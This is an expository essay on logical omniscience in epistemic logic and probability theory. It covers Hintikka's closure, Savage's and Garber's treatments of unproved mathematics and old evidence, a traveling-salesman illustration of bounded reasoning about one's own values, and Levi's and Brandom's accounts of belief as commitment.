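# Logical Omniscience and Knowledge of One's Own Commitments in Idealized Reasoning

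## What it means to know all that follows from one's beliefs and values

Logical omniscience means knowing every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one believes. No human is logically omniscient. For example, a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, even though the rules determine the answer. Theorists in probability theory, epistemic logic (the formal study of knowledge and belief) and the philosophy of rationality still usually assume logical omniscience because it makes the mathematics much simpler.

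The assumption becomes harder to ignore in theories of what people want. Some philosophers and theorists of artificial intelligence hold that what a person really wants is what an improved version of that person would want, an approach sometimes called extrapolated volition. Anyone who takes this view must decide what the improved version knows. If it knows everything that follows from the person's beliefs and values, it is an unbounded ideal, an imagined reasoner with no limits of time, memory or computing power. The actual person, a bounded reasoner, may then be unable to work out or even check its conclusions. If it knows less, the theorist has to say where the improvement stops and why.

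### Closure and its weaker relatives

"Logical omniscience" is a loose label for a family of conditions. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven of them for knowledge, and three matter here. Restated for belief, they are:

- Believing all logical truths. If logic alone makes a claim true, the person believes it, however long the claim is.
- Closure. If some claims that the person believes together entail a further claim, the person believes that claim too.
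- Treating logically equivalent claims alike. If two claims are true in exactly the same logically possible circumstances, the person believes both or neither.

Closure is the strongest condition because it implies the others. A logical truth follows from anything, so a person who believes anything and satisfies closure believes every logical truth. Equivalent claims entail each other, so the person also believes both of them or neither. But believing every logical truth does not guarantee closure. Someone might believe every logical truth, including "if these axioms hold, so does this theorem", and also believe the axioms, yet not believe the theorem because they never put the two together.

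Formal models tend to impose all three at once. In the standard model, which is based on the logician Jaakko Hintikka's work, a person knows whatever holds in every possible world that she cannot rule out. Logical truths hold in all worlds, and a consequence holds wherever its premises do. She is therefore logically omniscient by construction, as Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*.

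The result is plainly false of people. Parikh (2007) points out in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* that, under closure, anyone who knew Peano's axioms (a standard starting point for the arithmetic of whole numbers) would know all the theorems that follow from them. Parikh distinguishes two ways of falling short. An incomplete reasoner fails to endorse something that follows from what she endorses, while an incoherent reasoner denies it. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks a slave boy how to double the area of a square of side two, and the boy starts out with both faults. He says that a square of side four has an area of eight, although he knows enough arithmetic to work out that the area is sixteen.

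People can also fail to see what follows from their beliefs when the proof is short. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, then the ball costs five cents. Yet 47 of 93 Princeton students got this wrong, in results that Parikh takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

Closure would also make a person with contradictory beliefs believe every claim, because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. A theorist who wants to extend a real person's beliefs to all their consequences must therefore first remove any contradictions, and logic does not determine which belief to give up.

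People can also fail to treat equivalent claims alike because they lack a concept that one of the claims uses. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III of England could judge that England was able to avoid war with France. Adding "and England either can or cannot avoid nuclear war with France" produces a logically equivalent claim, since the addition is true whatever happens. But William had no concept of nuclear war, and more time to think would not have given him one. An idealized William would therefore need new concepts as well as more computing power.

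### What an ideal might know

An improved version of a person could know more facts, more of the consequences of her beliefs, more of the consequences of her values, or more about which beliefs and values she has. Phrases such as "fully informed" do not distinguish among these.

A logically omniscient person without a forecast knows no more about tomorrow's rain than anyone else without one, and most theorists do not consider this ignorance irrational. Requiring someone to believe every truth would also create a problem. *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, a defence of the study of perfect rationality, gives the example of a person who is uncertain of some true claim. It is then also true that they are uncertain of it. To believe every actual truth, they would have to believe both the claim and that they are uncertain of it. But if they believed the claim, they would no longer be uncertain of it,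 so the second belief would be false.

Knowledge of one's own mind is a further idealization. "It is raining" does not entail "I believe that it is raining", so closure alone does not prevent a person from being mistaken about what she believes. Logicians who want to exclude such mistakes add separate axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives the axiom that whoever knows a claim knows that she knows it. Halpern and Pucella pair it with a second axiom, that whoever does not know a claim knows that she does not. People can also be mistaken about their values. A man may sincerely report that he prefers quiet to company, yet seek out company every weekend. An idealized reasoner who starts from his report may well give him different advice from one who starts from the preference he acts on.

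Values seldom imply a choice without factual premises. In Parikh's example, someone takes an umbrella only if she both believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry. In what follows, "the consequences of her values" therefore means the consequences of her values and beliefs together.

The same holds when beliefs come in degrees. Under the standard rule for choice under uncertainty, a person weights the value of each possible outcome by her credence in it (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1) and chooses the act with the highest total. If her credence in rain rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and her dislike of getting wet stays the same, a different act may have the highest total.

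One partial exception is that a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water seems bound to prefer tea to water, whatever the facts are. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* lists this requirement, transitivity, among the constraints of ideal practical rationality. But transitivity is a norm for preferences, and logic alone does not rule out circular preferences.

What follows from a person's values depends partly on her beliefs, including the false ones. If she wrongly thinks that a bridge is open, her beliefs and values may commit her to taking a route across it. A theory of what she really wants must specify whether to correct her false beliefs before working out what follows from her beliefs and values. It can also include the correction without the second step.

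### The shortest round trip

An example isolates the logical part of the problem. A traveller must visit 20 towns, starting and ending at home, and she wants the shortest round trip. She knows that this is all she cares about. She also has a complete and accurate table of the 190 distances between the towns. Assume that exactly one route is shortest, counting a route and its reverse as the same.

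No fact is missing, since the length of every route follows from the table by addition. Yet she cannot say which route she wants.

She could list the routes. From home there are 19 choices for the first town, 18 for the next, and so on, which gives 19! = 19 × 18 × ... × 1 orders. Each route appears twice, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10^16, routes to compare.

Listing is wasteful, however. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a better method. For every set of towns S, and every town k in the set, it records the length g(S, k) of the shortest path that leaves home, passes through all of S and finishes at k. For a set with one town, the table gives the answer. For a larger set, the traveller considers each town m that might come just before k, looks up the best path to m that she has already recorded, adds the distance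 d(m, k), and keeps the smallest sum:

g(S, k) = min over m of [g(S without k, m) + d(m, k)]

When S contains every town except home, she adds the distance back from k and takes the smallest total.

The method saves work by discarding partial routes. Suppose that she has visited ten particular towns and is now in one of them. She could have visited the other nine in 9! = 362,880 orders, but the rest of the journey is the same problem whichever order she chose. Only the shortest of these partial routes can belong to the shortest round trip, so she can forget the others.

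The running time for n towns is proportional to n²2ⁿ (Cook, 2017, *In pursuit of the traveling salesman*). The table below compares that figure with the number of routes, (n − 1)!/2, assuming a computer that performs a billion steps a second and needs one step to examine a route.

| Towns | Routes to list | Time to list them | Held-Karp steps (n²2ⁿ) | Time for Held-Karp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 × 10^16 | 2 years | 4 × 10^8 | 0.4 seconds |
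| 33 | 1.3 × 10^35 | 4 × 10^18 years | 9 × 10^12 | 2.6 hours |
| 60 | 7 × 10^79 | 2 × 10^63 years | 4 × 10^21 | 130,000 years |

A person working by hand at one step a second, without sleep, would need about 13 years to solve the 20-town problem with the Held-Karp method. With a laptop, she would have the answer almost immediately. What she can find out about her own wishes therefore depends heavily on her tools and on which methods other people have discovered.

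These figures describe particular methods, and many large cases turn out to be easy. In *More Tours of South Korea*, researchers at the University of Waterloo report an optimal walk past 383 mountain peaks, computed in 0.88 seconds on a desktop machine. Their *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* comes with a proof that no shorter tour exists for the travel times they used. A modern solver can routinely handle sixty towns, even though there are far too many routes to list. But no known method is guaranteed to solve every possible table quickly. According to Andoni, Dallant and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal chain density, entropy, and space-time tradeoffs for the TSP*, the 1962 method is still the fastest exact one in the worst case.

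Having the right route is also different from knowing that it is right. Cook describes a contest that Procter & Gamble ran in 1962, with a $10,000 prize for the shortest tour of 33 locations. Several contestants submitted what later proved to be the optimal tour, but nobody at the time could be sure that it was. Anyone can check that a tour is shorter than 10,000 miles by adding up its distances, but proving that no other tour is shorter requires an argument that covers every possible tour.

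The traveller wants whichever route is shortest, and the table determines which route that is, even before anyone has computed it. The question for any theory that credits people with the consequences of their values is whether this is enough for her to already want that particular route.

### Undecidability

The traveller's problem is finite, so she could eventually solve it by listing every possibility. An ideal reasoner who solves it differs from her only in speed and memory. Arithmetic poses a harder problem, because no program can determine for every claim whether it follows from the axioms.

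Half of the task is possible, because a program can generate every proof in order of length and print each conclusion. If a claim follows from the axioms, it will eventually appear. If it does not follow, the program keeps running, and the claim's absence so far never shows that it won't appear later.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly report, for every claim, whether it follows from the axioms of arithmetic. Suppose there were such a program, called the sorter. For every computer program, there is an arithmetical claim that amounts to "this program eventually stops". If the program stops, the axioms prove the claim, since a proof need only record the run. If it never stops, the claim is false, so the axioms do not prove it, assuming they prove no falsehoods. The sorter would therefore reveal whether any given program stops. But a programmer could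 then write a program that runs the sorter on the claim about itself, stops if the sorter reports that the claim does not follow, and runs forever if the sorter reports that it does. The sorter would be wrong about this program, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct.

The theorem rules out a general method that works for all claims. It does not show that any particular claim is beyond reach, and mathematicians settle individual claims all the time. For any consistent list of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a program could write out, some truths about whole numbers do not follow from it. A person who knew every consequence of Peano's axioms would therefore still not know every truth about whole numbers.

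Suppose an unbounded reasoner knows exactly those arithmetical claims that follow from the axioms, and also knows, of each claim, whether she knows it. She could then sort every claim by whether it follows from the axioms, so by the theorem no computer program, however fast, could be that reasoner. Values can raise similar questions. An engineer may want to install a control program only if it will never issue a certain command. Even with the program's full text, if the program may use unlimited time and memory, no single method answers her question for every program she might be offered.

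### What the ideal is for

How much any of this matters depends on the job that the ideal has to do.

Sometimes logical omniscience is a simplifying assumption, like the frictionless plane in physics. Yap, in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, treats the ideal knowers of epistemic logic as descriptive devices comparable to idealized scientific models. Such a model is acceptable as long as the features it leaves out make little difference to the result. Halpern and Pucella give cases where they make a great deal of difference. Some security systems rely on attackers being unable to factor a very large number. The factors follow from the number, so a logically omniscient attacker would know them, and a model with such attackers would be useless for studying the security of these systems.

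Other writers use the ideal as a standard for criticism. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* maintains that ideal norms are real norms that apply to human beings who fail to satisfy them. It also cautions that getting closer to the ideal may not always be an improvement. Parikh's incoherent reasoner, for instance, would believe everything if she became complete without first becoming coherent. A standard can be useful even when nobody knows what would fully satisfy it. For example, we can show that a traveller chose badly by finding a shorter route, even if we don't know the shortest one.

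Theories that define what a person wants as what an ideal version of her would choose need that version's exact choice. Suppose a driver wants the shortest route and has a table of distances that determines it. A nearly shortest route may be good enough for predicting where she will drive, but it is not the one her values and her table pick out. If no one can compute that route, a defender of the theory can still maintain that it is what she wants, but must then explain what makes the answer hers when neither she nor anyone advising her could find it.

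## 1954 to 1983: Probability theory meets unproved mathematics

In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage published *The Foundations of Statistics*, setting out a theory of personal probabilities, or credences. He listed postulates for preferences among acts, including transitivity, and proved that anyone who satisfies them all chooses as if she had credences that obey the axioms of probability and preferred the act with the highest expected value. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* credits him with making a compelling case that people should choose this way.

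The axioms bring logical omniscience with them. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, gives them in a standard form:

- Every logical truth has probability 1.
- No claim has a negative probability.
- If two claims logically exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Savage represented a claim as the set of possible states of the world in which it is true. A logical truth holds in every state, so its set contains all of them and its probability is 1.

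The axioms also constrain credences in the consequences of a belief. Suppose that p entails q. Then p and not-q exclude each other, so a person's credences in them add up to at most 1. Her credences in q and not-q add up to exactly 1. So her credence in p cannot be higher than her credence in q. If she is certain of Peano's axioms, she must be certain of every theorem that follows from them. The traveller with the table of distances must likewise be certain which of her 6 × 10^16 routes is the shortest.

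Savage described this problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). His example was a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To satisfy the theory completely, she would have to work out the digit first, and Savage conceded that this would be wasteful whenever the work cost more than she could win. The philosopher Ian Hacking opened his reply with this remark and considered the problem entirely general.

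Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) give a specific version of the example in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, since any statement implies a mathematical truth, so a coherent person must be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not computed the digit would more sensibly have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7, because there are ten digits and she has no reason to favour one.

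Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox. Suppose a bet costs 50 cents and pays $10 if a particular digit is a 7, and computing the digit costs $20. Someone with credence 0.1 that it is a 7 values the bet at $1, so she should buy it without computing the digit. Amending the theory to treat the computation as an experiment, to be paid for only when the expected gain exceeds the cost, does not produce this advice. An experiment has an expected gain only for someone who is unsure of its result, and a coherent person already has credence 1 or 0 in every claim about the digit. The theory therefore implies that no computation is ever worth paying for, even though nobody can comply with the theory without the results.

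### Hintikka's defence of closure

Logicians ran into the same difficulty in 1962, when Hintikka published *Knowledge and Belief*, the source of the possible-worlds model described in the previous section. In this model, a person learns by ruling out worlds. If she does not know whether it is raining, it is raining in some of the worlds she considers possible and not in others. When she sees rain, she rules out the worlds where it is not raining.

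A proof rules out no possible worlds, because its conclusion already holds in every world where its premises do. On this model, a mathematician who finishes a proof after seven years has learned nothing. Jago objects that the mathematical community clearly learned something new when it obtained the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Hintikka interpreted closure as a condition on what a person can defend, not as a claim that real people know all the consequences of what they know. Suppose a treasurer knows every figure in a set of accounts but says she does not know the total. An auditor then adds up the figures in front of her, and she accepts each step. In Hintikka's view, it would now be irrational for her to keep saying she does not know the total. Her position was therefore indefensible from the start, even though what she said was true. Closure for belief has the same reading. A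 person who believes the figures cannot defensibly keep withholding belief in the total once she has seen the sum.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm replied that Hintikka had misplaced the fault. He saw nothing wrong with the statement that the treasurer does not know the total. If anything deserved criticism, it was her failure to add up the figures.

Jago finds a further problem in the phrase "an argument that the person would accept". Taken literally, it does not match the logic. In the logic, people know consequences that are too long for anyone to read, and nobody would accept an argument that they could not read. Some mathematicians also reject certain classical forms of argument on principle. Conversely, almost everyone accepts that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time, but logic alone does not prove it. Hintikka could make the match exact by replacing the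 phrase with "there is a proof", but he would then no longer be explaining the rule that people know what follows from their knowledge, because his only justification would be that it follows.

The defensibility reading therefore works best after somebody has produced the argument. It gives the auditor a good reply to the treasurer. It has much less force against the traveller with 20 towns, because nobody has shown the traveller an argument and the calculation would have taken at least 13 years by hand.

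*Omniscience and Semantic Information*, a later defence of idealization in epistemic logic, suggests two other ways to keep Hintikka's rules. A logician can restrict them to imaginary believers with virtually unlimited memory and speed, or can give "knows" a technical sense that covers whatever is implicit in a person's information. In this sense the treasurer knew the total all along, though she still had to do some work before she could use it.

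By 1975 Hintikka had decided to change the model by adding worlds that contain a contradiction too well hidden for the person to notice. He constructed them by comparing checking a claim to drawing objects from an urn. "Every number has a larger number" takes two draws, one for any number and one for a larger number. The contents of the urn stay the same in an ordinary world, but in one of the new worlds they change after a certain number of draws, which affects only claims that take more draws than that. A person can then know a claim that takes two draws without knowing a consequence of it that takes five.

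This reduces omniscience but leaves much of it in place, because the words "and", "or" and "not" require no draws. The person still knows every logical truth that depends on these words alone. A truth table for such a claim lists every combination of truth values for its component claims, so 60 components require 2^60 (about 10^18) rows. A computer that checks a billion rows a second would need more than 36 years.

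### The Dutch book argument

Hintikka's defence concerned knowledge and belief. For credences, the best-known argument that omniscience is a real requirement comes from betting. It goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and it treats a credence as a price. A person whose credence in rain is 0.6 considers $0.60 a fair price at which to buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if it rains. A Dutch book is a set of bets that she considers individually fair but that together lose her money whatever happens. De Finetti proved that if a person's prices do not allow a Dutch book, her credences obey the axioms of probability.

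Suppose she has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. A bookmaker sells her a bet on each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of them pays $1, so she loses $0.20 whether or not it rains.

Now suppose that L is a logical truth with a long proof that she has not seen. Her credence in L is 0.9 and her credence in not-L is 0.1, so the two add up to 1 and she has not repeated the mistake about rain. She sells the bookmaker a bet on L for $0.90. The bet must pay $1, because L is true in every possible state of the world:

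$0.90 received − $1.00 paid = −$0.10

The same calculation works for any credence below 1, so only credence 1 protects her completely. At 0.99 she loses one cent on each bet, and the bookmaker can buy as many bets as she will sell.

The first bookmaker needs to know only her prices. She could discover the loss herself by adding them, and would presumably then correct them. The second bookmaker has to know that L is true before he can plan his win, because he can't tell from her prices which side to take. If he buys a bet on an unproved claim for $0.90 and the claim is false, he loses the $0.90. If he sells her the bet at the same price and the claim is true, he loses $0.10.

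Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the point that, to run a Dutch book of de Finetti's kind, a bookmaker needs only to know one logical fact that the other person does not. But anyone with better information can win money this way. Someone who has heard the result of a horse race can bet profitably against people who have not, and we do not call the losers irrational.

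A defender of the argument can reply that the person who bet on the wrong horse would have won if the race had gone differently, whereas the person who sold the bet on L would have lost in every possible state. This is true if we count only logically possible states, but without the proof she cannot tell that the states in which L is false are impossible. The argument shows that her price for L was bad. To show that she was irrational to offer it, a defender would also have to show that she should have judged her prices against a list of states she could not draw up. Later theorists of logical uncertainty kept the betting test but limited the bookmaker to strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently.

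### Two early repairs

If a person can rationally be uncertain of a logical truth, a theory of credence has to say how her uncertainty may change. In 1950, the British statistician I. J. Good suggested that coherence should be relative to what a person knows about logic. He later proposed that probabilities can change through thought alone, and called his view "evolving" and then "dynamic" probability.

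Good discussed the idea in more than one paper, including a 1977 paper on computer chess. In chess, for example, a player might look at a position and give White a probability of 0.6 of having a forced win. She then analyses a few moves further, finds a good defence for Black and lowers the probability to 0.3. Her estimate has changed only because she has worked out more of what the rules and the position imply, not because the pieces have moved or anyone has told her anything.

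According to Garber's 1983 paper *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Good never developed the proposal systematically. Garber reconstructs it as the rule that a person who learns that p entails q should raise her credence in q given p to 1, and then adjust her other credences until they are as coherent as her knowledge of logic allows.

The rule does not settle how she should make the adjustment. Suppose that she has credence 0.4 in a theory and credence 0.3 that the theory and a certain prediction are both true. She then proves that the theory implies the prediction, so the two credences must become equal. She can lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5. Her confidence in the theory falls in the first case, stays the same in the second and rises in the third. Garber also points out that coherence becomes a goal for the end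 of inquiry, because the theorems of probability would apply to her credences only once she had worked everything out. He thinks we could probably learn to accept this.

Hacking's repair, published in 1967 in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, changes the axioms. As Dogramaci summarizes it, a person must give a logical truth credence 1 only when she knows that it is a logical truth, and must add her credences in two claims only when she knows that they exclude each other. A person who has not computed the digit of π can then have credence 0.1 that it is a 7. Once she computes it, she must change her credence to 1 or 0. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew later developed the proposal.

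The repair fits the treasurer and the traveller well, but it weakens the constraints on credences. Coherent credences have a rich mathematical structure because the axioms apply to every claim at once. Under Hacking's version, the axioms apply only to the logical relations the person knows, and Garber complains that little of the structure survives. Someone may be more confident of Peano's axioms than of a theorem that follows from them, as long as she does not know that it follows. She also loses the guarantee against a Dutch book, since a bookmaker with a proof can still profit from her.

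The repair also gives her little guidance before she has a proof. She knows that exactly one of the ten possible digits is right, so her credences in them must add up to 1. But the repair allows her to give 0.97 to the digit 7 and divide the remaining 0.03 among the other nine. Garrabrant and colleagues note that such relaxations leave open how to assign probabilities while a logical relationship is suspected but unproved.

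The restriction now depends on what it takes to know that something is a logical truth. If we combined Hacking's axioms with Hintikka's model of knowledge, everyone would know every logical truth, and the restriction would exempt nobody. It therefore needs an account on which knowledge is not closed under logical consequence. The restriction also makes the requirement hard for a person to apply to herself. Dogramaci mentions that the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles presented publicly contained an error. A mathematician who accepted that proof might have thought she was required to be certain of the theorem, but she did not yet know it was true.

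### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

Many philosophers tolerated these difficulties because they considered logical omniscience a harmless simplification in the study of empirical science. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour described a kind of scientific argument for which it was not harmless.

The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun, and nineteenth-century astronomers established that it moves faster than Newton's theory could explain. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravitation accounted for the difference. This counted as strong support for the theory, although the evidence was more than half a century old.

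Bayesians, who model rational belief with credences, usually hold that a person who learns some evidence e should change her credence in a theory T to her earlier credence in T given e. Bayes' theorem gives the result:

P(T given e) = P(T) × P(e given T) / P(e)

Einstein was already certain of the evidence in 1915, so P(e) = 1. Then P(e given T) is also 1, and the right-hand side reduces to P(T), so the evidence does not change his confidence in the theory. Glymour called this result, that old evidence cannot confirm a new theory, an absurdity.

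Garber traced the result to logical omniscience. A logically omniscient physicist would see every consequence of a theory as soon as she considered it, so her first credence in general relativity would already reflect the fact that it implies Mercury's motion. Old evidence would indeed add nothing for her. Einstein, however, had to find out what his equations implied, and his confidence rose because he learned that the theory implied a fact he already knew.

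An account of how people learn from experience must therefore also explain how they learn logic. Garber thought the usual Bayesian view was absurd in any case. On that view, a person is irrational if she does not know the smallest prime number above one million, but not if she does not know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

Good's rule does not help here. It requires Einstein to raise his credence in e given T to 1, but he is certain of e, so that credence is already 1. Garber wanted Einstein to update on the implication itself, as he would on a new observation. This requires a credence below 1 in "T implies e", which the ordinary axioms appear to rule out.

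Garber got around the prohibition by narrowing the problem. He compared Bayesian theory to a pocket calculator, into which a scientist enters only the claims that matter for the question at hand. For Mercury, these are the theory, the evidence, and the claim that the theory implies the evidence. Each is entered as an unanalysed unit, without the equations that make the third claim true. A possible state of the world is now any assignment of "true" or "false" to the three claims. In some of these states the implication fails, so a person can have a credence below 1 in it and remain coherent. A bookmaker with the proof could still take her money, but she would no longer lose in every possible state.

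Without a further rule, "T implies e" would be only a label. Garber therefore required that a person give no credence to T being true and implying e while e is false. He then proved that she could still be uncertain of almost every implication between the claims in her language.

The following numbers are invented, and come from Garber's own illustration. The scientist is certain of the evidence, so only four combinations have any probability:

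| | T implies e | T does not imply e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| T is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

At first her credence in the theory is 0.4. Then she completes the derivation and learns that T implies e, which eliminates the second column. This leaves 0.3 for "T is true" and 0.1 for "T is false", so her new credence in the theory is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. She has made no new observation, and her credence in the evidence was 1 throughout.

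The main objection is that whether her credence rises depends entirely on the numbers chosen. If the entries in the first row are changed to 0.1 and 0.3, and those in the second to 0.3 and 0.3, the totals are the same as before, but her credence in the theory falls from 0.4 to 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 when she learns of the implication. Garber proved that her credence rises only if she thinks the implication is more likely to hold if the theory is true than if it is false. He admitted that he could not specify in any illuminating way when a person ought to think so.

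One can make a reasonable case for the condition with Mercury. If a theory of gravitation is true, it should account for the known motions of the planets, while a false theory would get Mercury exactly right only by luck. This reasoning would not apply to a hypothesis in biology, which we do not expect to imply anything about planets whether it is true or false. But the case rests on our understanding of what theories of gravitation are for, not on the formalism. The formalism does not even ensure that "implies" means implication. Garber concedes in a note that his added rule would be satisfied if "T implies e" simply meant "T and e are both true".

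The solution also applies only when someone discovers that a theory implies the evidence. A physicist today who has long known that general relativity implies Mercury's motion gains no confidence in the theory from being reminded of this, yet she still regards the motion as good evidence for it. Garber treated this as a separate problem and assumed that the answer depended on how much the evidence would have raised her confidence if she had not already known it.

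In a companion paper, *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey added to this treatment and preferred to call the difficulty the problem of "new explanation of common knowledge". Two 2015 proposals, one by Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson and the other by Jan Sprenger, extended the approach to theories that explain the old evidence without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these versions are either unsound or poorly motivated. In *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, Fleisher (2021) looks for an answer in the idea that a person's beliefs are divided into fragments.

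Glymour agreed that the discovery of a logical or structural connection between theory and evidence is what matters. He doubted that credences had much to do with this connection, since scientists who favour different theories often agree about which evidence bears on those theories. For him the interesting question was what the connection consists in, and he thought a rule about rising credences, even a correct one, would be the least interesting part of the answer.

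## 1980 to 1997: Being committed to more than one has worked out

Hacking and Garber responded to logical omniscience by relaxing the requirements on credences, while the American philosopher Isaac Levi kept strict requirements and reinterpreted them. From *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) to *The Covenant of Reason* (1997), he treated a belief as a commitment, somewhat like a promise. Someone who promises to look after a friend's house has to deal with a burst pipe, even if she never thought about pipes when she promised. Similarly, a person's beliefs commit her to whatever follows from them. On this view, closure describes what believers are bound to accept, whether or not they have accepted it.

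### Commitment and performance

Levi's theory concerns full belief, or certainty. A person who fully believes a claim does not count its falsehood as a serious possibility. In *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, Levi (1999) gives the example of Jones, whose beliefs commit him to believing that Bill is Joe's father. Jones at least partly fulfils this commitment if he would say that Bill is Joe's father when asked, or would invite Joe to a party for all of Bill's children. The commitment is the obligation to have such dispositions, and Jones's performance is how far he has them and acts on them.

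Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, illustrates the difference between commitment and performance. A woman believes that the French city of Nancy is south of Hamburg. She looks at a map and comes to believe that Helsinki is north of Hamburg. Her beliefs now commit her to the claim that Nancy is south of Helsinki, although this has not occurred to her. When she notices it later, her performance changes but her commitments do not.

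The same goes for the traveller with 20 towns to visit. Once she has the table of distances and wants the shortest round trip, she is committed to one particular route. News of a new road might change that commitment, but when her laptop finishes calculating the route, she is only able to fulfil the commitment she already had.

People fail to fulfil their commitments because they forget things, cannot do the calculation or are too upset to think. Levi holds that the commitments remain in force and oblige a person to take steps to improve her performance. Hintikka's defensibility reading imposed no such duty on the treasurer before the auditor arrived. Hinzen's *The mind we do not change* lists Levi's remedies as therapy, training and prosthetic devices. The traveller, for example, could train by taking a mathematics course or use a laptop as a prosthetic device. Levi distinguishes these remedies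 from inquiry, in which a person looks for good reasons to change her commitments.

Levi did not expect anyone to meet all their commitments. He compared beliefs and value judgements to religious vows, which can impose obligations that only an angel could fulfil. He also opposed lowering the standard to something people can manage. However far theorists trim the principles of rationality, he argued, some situations will be too complex or stressful for people to satisfy what is left, so theorists will keep trimming until nothing interesting remains. Hinzen finds this persuasive. But the argument only refutes theorists who want a standard that everyone can meet in every situation. A theorist could stop trimming at a standard that people can usually meet with reasonable effort, and accept that they will sometimes fall short of it.

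Olsson raises a different difficulty. He thinks a theory of commitments is empty unless taking on a commitment makes a person at least somewhat more likely to fulfil it. The traveller meets this condition because her aim gives her a reason to open her laptop. It is less clear what she is obliged to do when a consequence is too remote for any person or machine to reach. She can still improve her methods in general, but she will never reach that consequence.

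### Values and choices

Levi applied the same scheme to values and choices. In *Rationality and commitment* (1994), he argues that principles of rationality should impose weak constraints on the coherence of a person's beliefs, values and choices together. The traveller's aim and her table commit her to valuing one route above the others, and so to choosing it if she can.

The constraints are weak because they do not specify what a person should value. Levi rejects attempts to derive substantial moral conclusions from rationality alone. For example, a miser whose beliefs and values fit together is not committed to generosity, however much he reasons.

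The commitments also don't include every truth. *The logic of full belief* (Levi 1997) contrasts Levi's position with that of the German logician Gottlob Frege, who took logic to be a system of very general truths. Frege held that we ought to think as logic prescribes because we ought to believe what is true. By the same reasoning, we ought to believe the true laws of physics, including those that nobody has discovered. Levi agrees with Frank Ramsey that a commitment to believe whatever is true is hopeless. The traveller's commitments therefore include the shortest route in her table but not a road that the table omits.

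### Brandom's scorekeeper

Levi says relatively little about who can hold a person to her commitments. The American philosopher Robert Brandom made this question central in *Making It Explicit* (1994). *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, the Preface Paradox, and Doxastic Commitments* (Skovgaard-Olsen 2015) uses Brandom's theory to address logical omniscience.

Brandom starts with conversation, where a speaker who asserts something takes on an obligation to defend it when someone appropriately challenges it. Her acknowledged commitments are the claims she is disposed to avow, and her consequential commitments are the claims that follow from these, whether or not she would avow them. If she asserts that Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia, she also commits herself to Philadelphia being east of Pittsburgh.

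Each person she talks to keeps score, tracking what she has committed herself to and whether she is entitled to it. She is entitled to a commitment if she can meet the challenges to it or if it needs no defence. Suppose she says Berlin is north of Behrendorf and Copenhagen is south of Behrendorf. A scorekeeper can add that Berlin is north of Copenhagen, point out that this is false, and ask which of her two claims she wants to withdraw.

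Brandom's examples involve inferences that depend on the meaning of words like "west", and Skovgaard-Olsen extends the account to logical consequence in general. He argues that an assertion lets other people use the claim as a starting point for their own inquiries. They will draw conclusions from it, so they need those conclusions to be acceptable too.

This version makes modest demands on people with limited reasoning ability. The scorekeeper may attribute any logical consequence of the speaker's claims to her but does not have to look for them all. The speaker has to respond only when somebody challenges her with one. The philosopher John MacFarlane had objected that similar principles seem to reward ignorance, because people who know less logic are freer to believe what they like. Skovgaard-Olsen replies that the responsibility never expires, so somebody can still challenge a speaker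 with a consequence worked out years later. This gives her a reason to study the consequences of her claims. But if nobody can ever work out a consequence, nobody will challenge her with it, and the obligation doesn't change what she has to do.

There is some evidence that people recognize these norms even when they do not follow them unaided. In the Wason selection task, a person sees four cards, such as E, K, 4 and 7, and must say which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only an E with an odd number or a 7 with a vowel would break the rule. Skovgaard-Olsen reports that about 10% of people solve the task alone, but that the success rate rose to about 70% when David Moshman and Molly Geil let people discuss it in groups. The transcripts suggest that some groups worked out the answer together,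 with no member knowing it at the start. This supports the idea that people accept logical criticism once they hear it, though only for an argument that takes a minute or two to follow.

The score also depends on who is keeping it. When a healer says that Pachamama will yield a poor harvest unless she is treated properly, a scorekeeper who does not believe in Pachamama can still report this as a claim about the earth, because he relies on his own view of what the healer is talking about. Scorekeepers can also differ over what a person's values commit her to. If she wrongly thinks a bridge is open, her values and beliefs may commit her to crossing it, but a friend who knows it is closed may say that her values commit her to another route.

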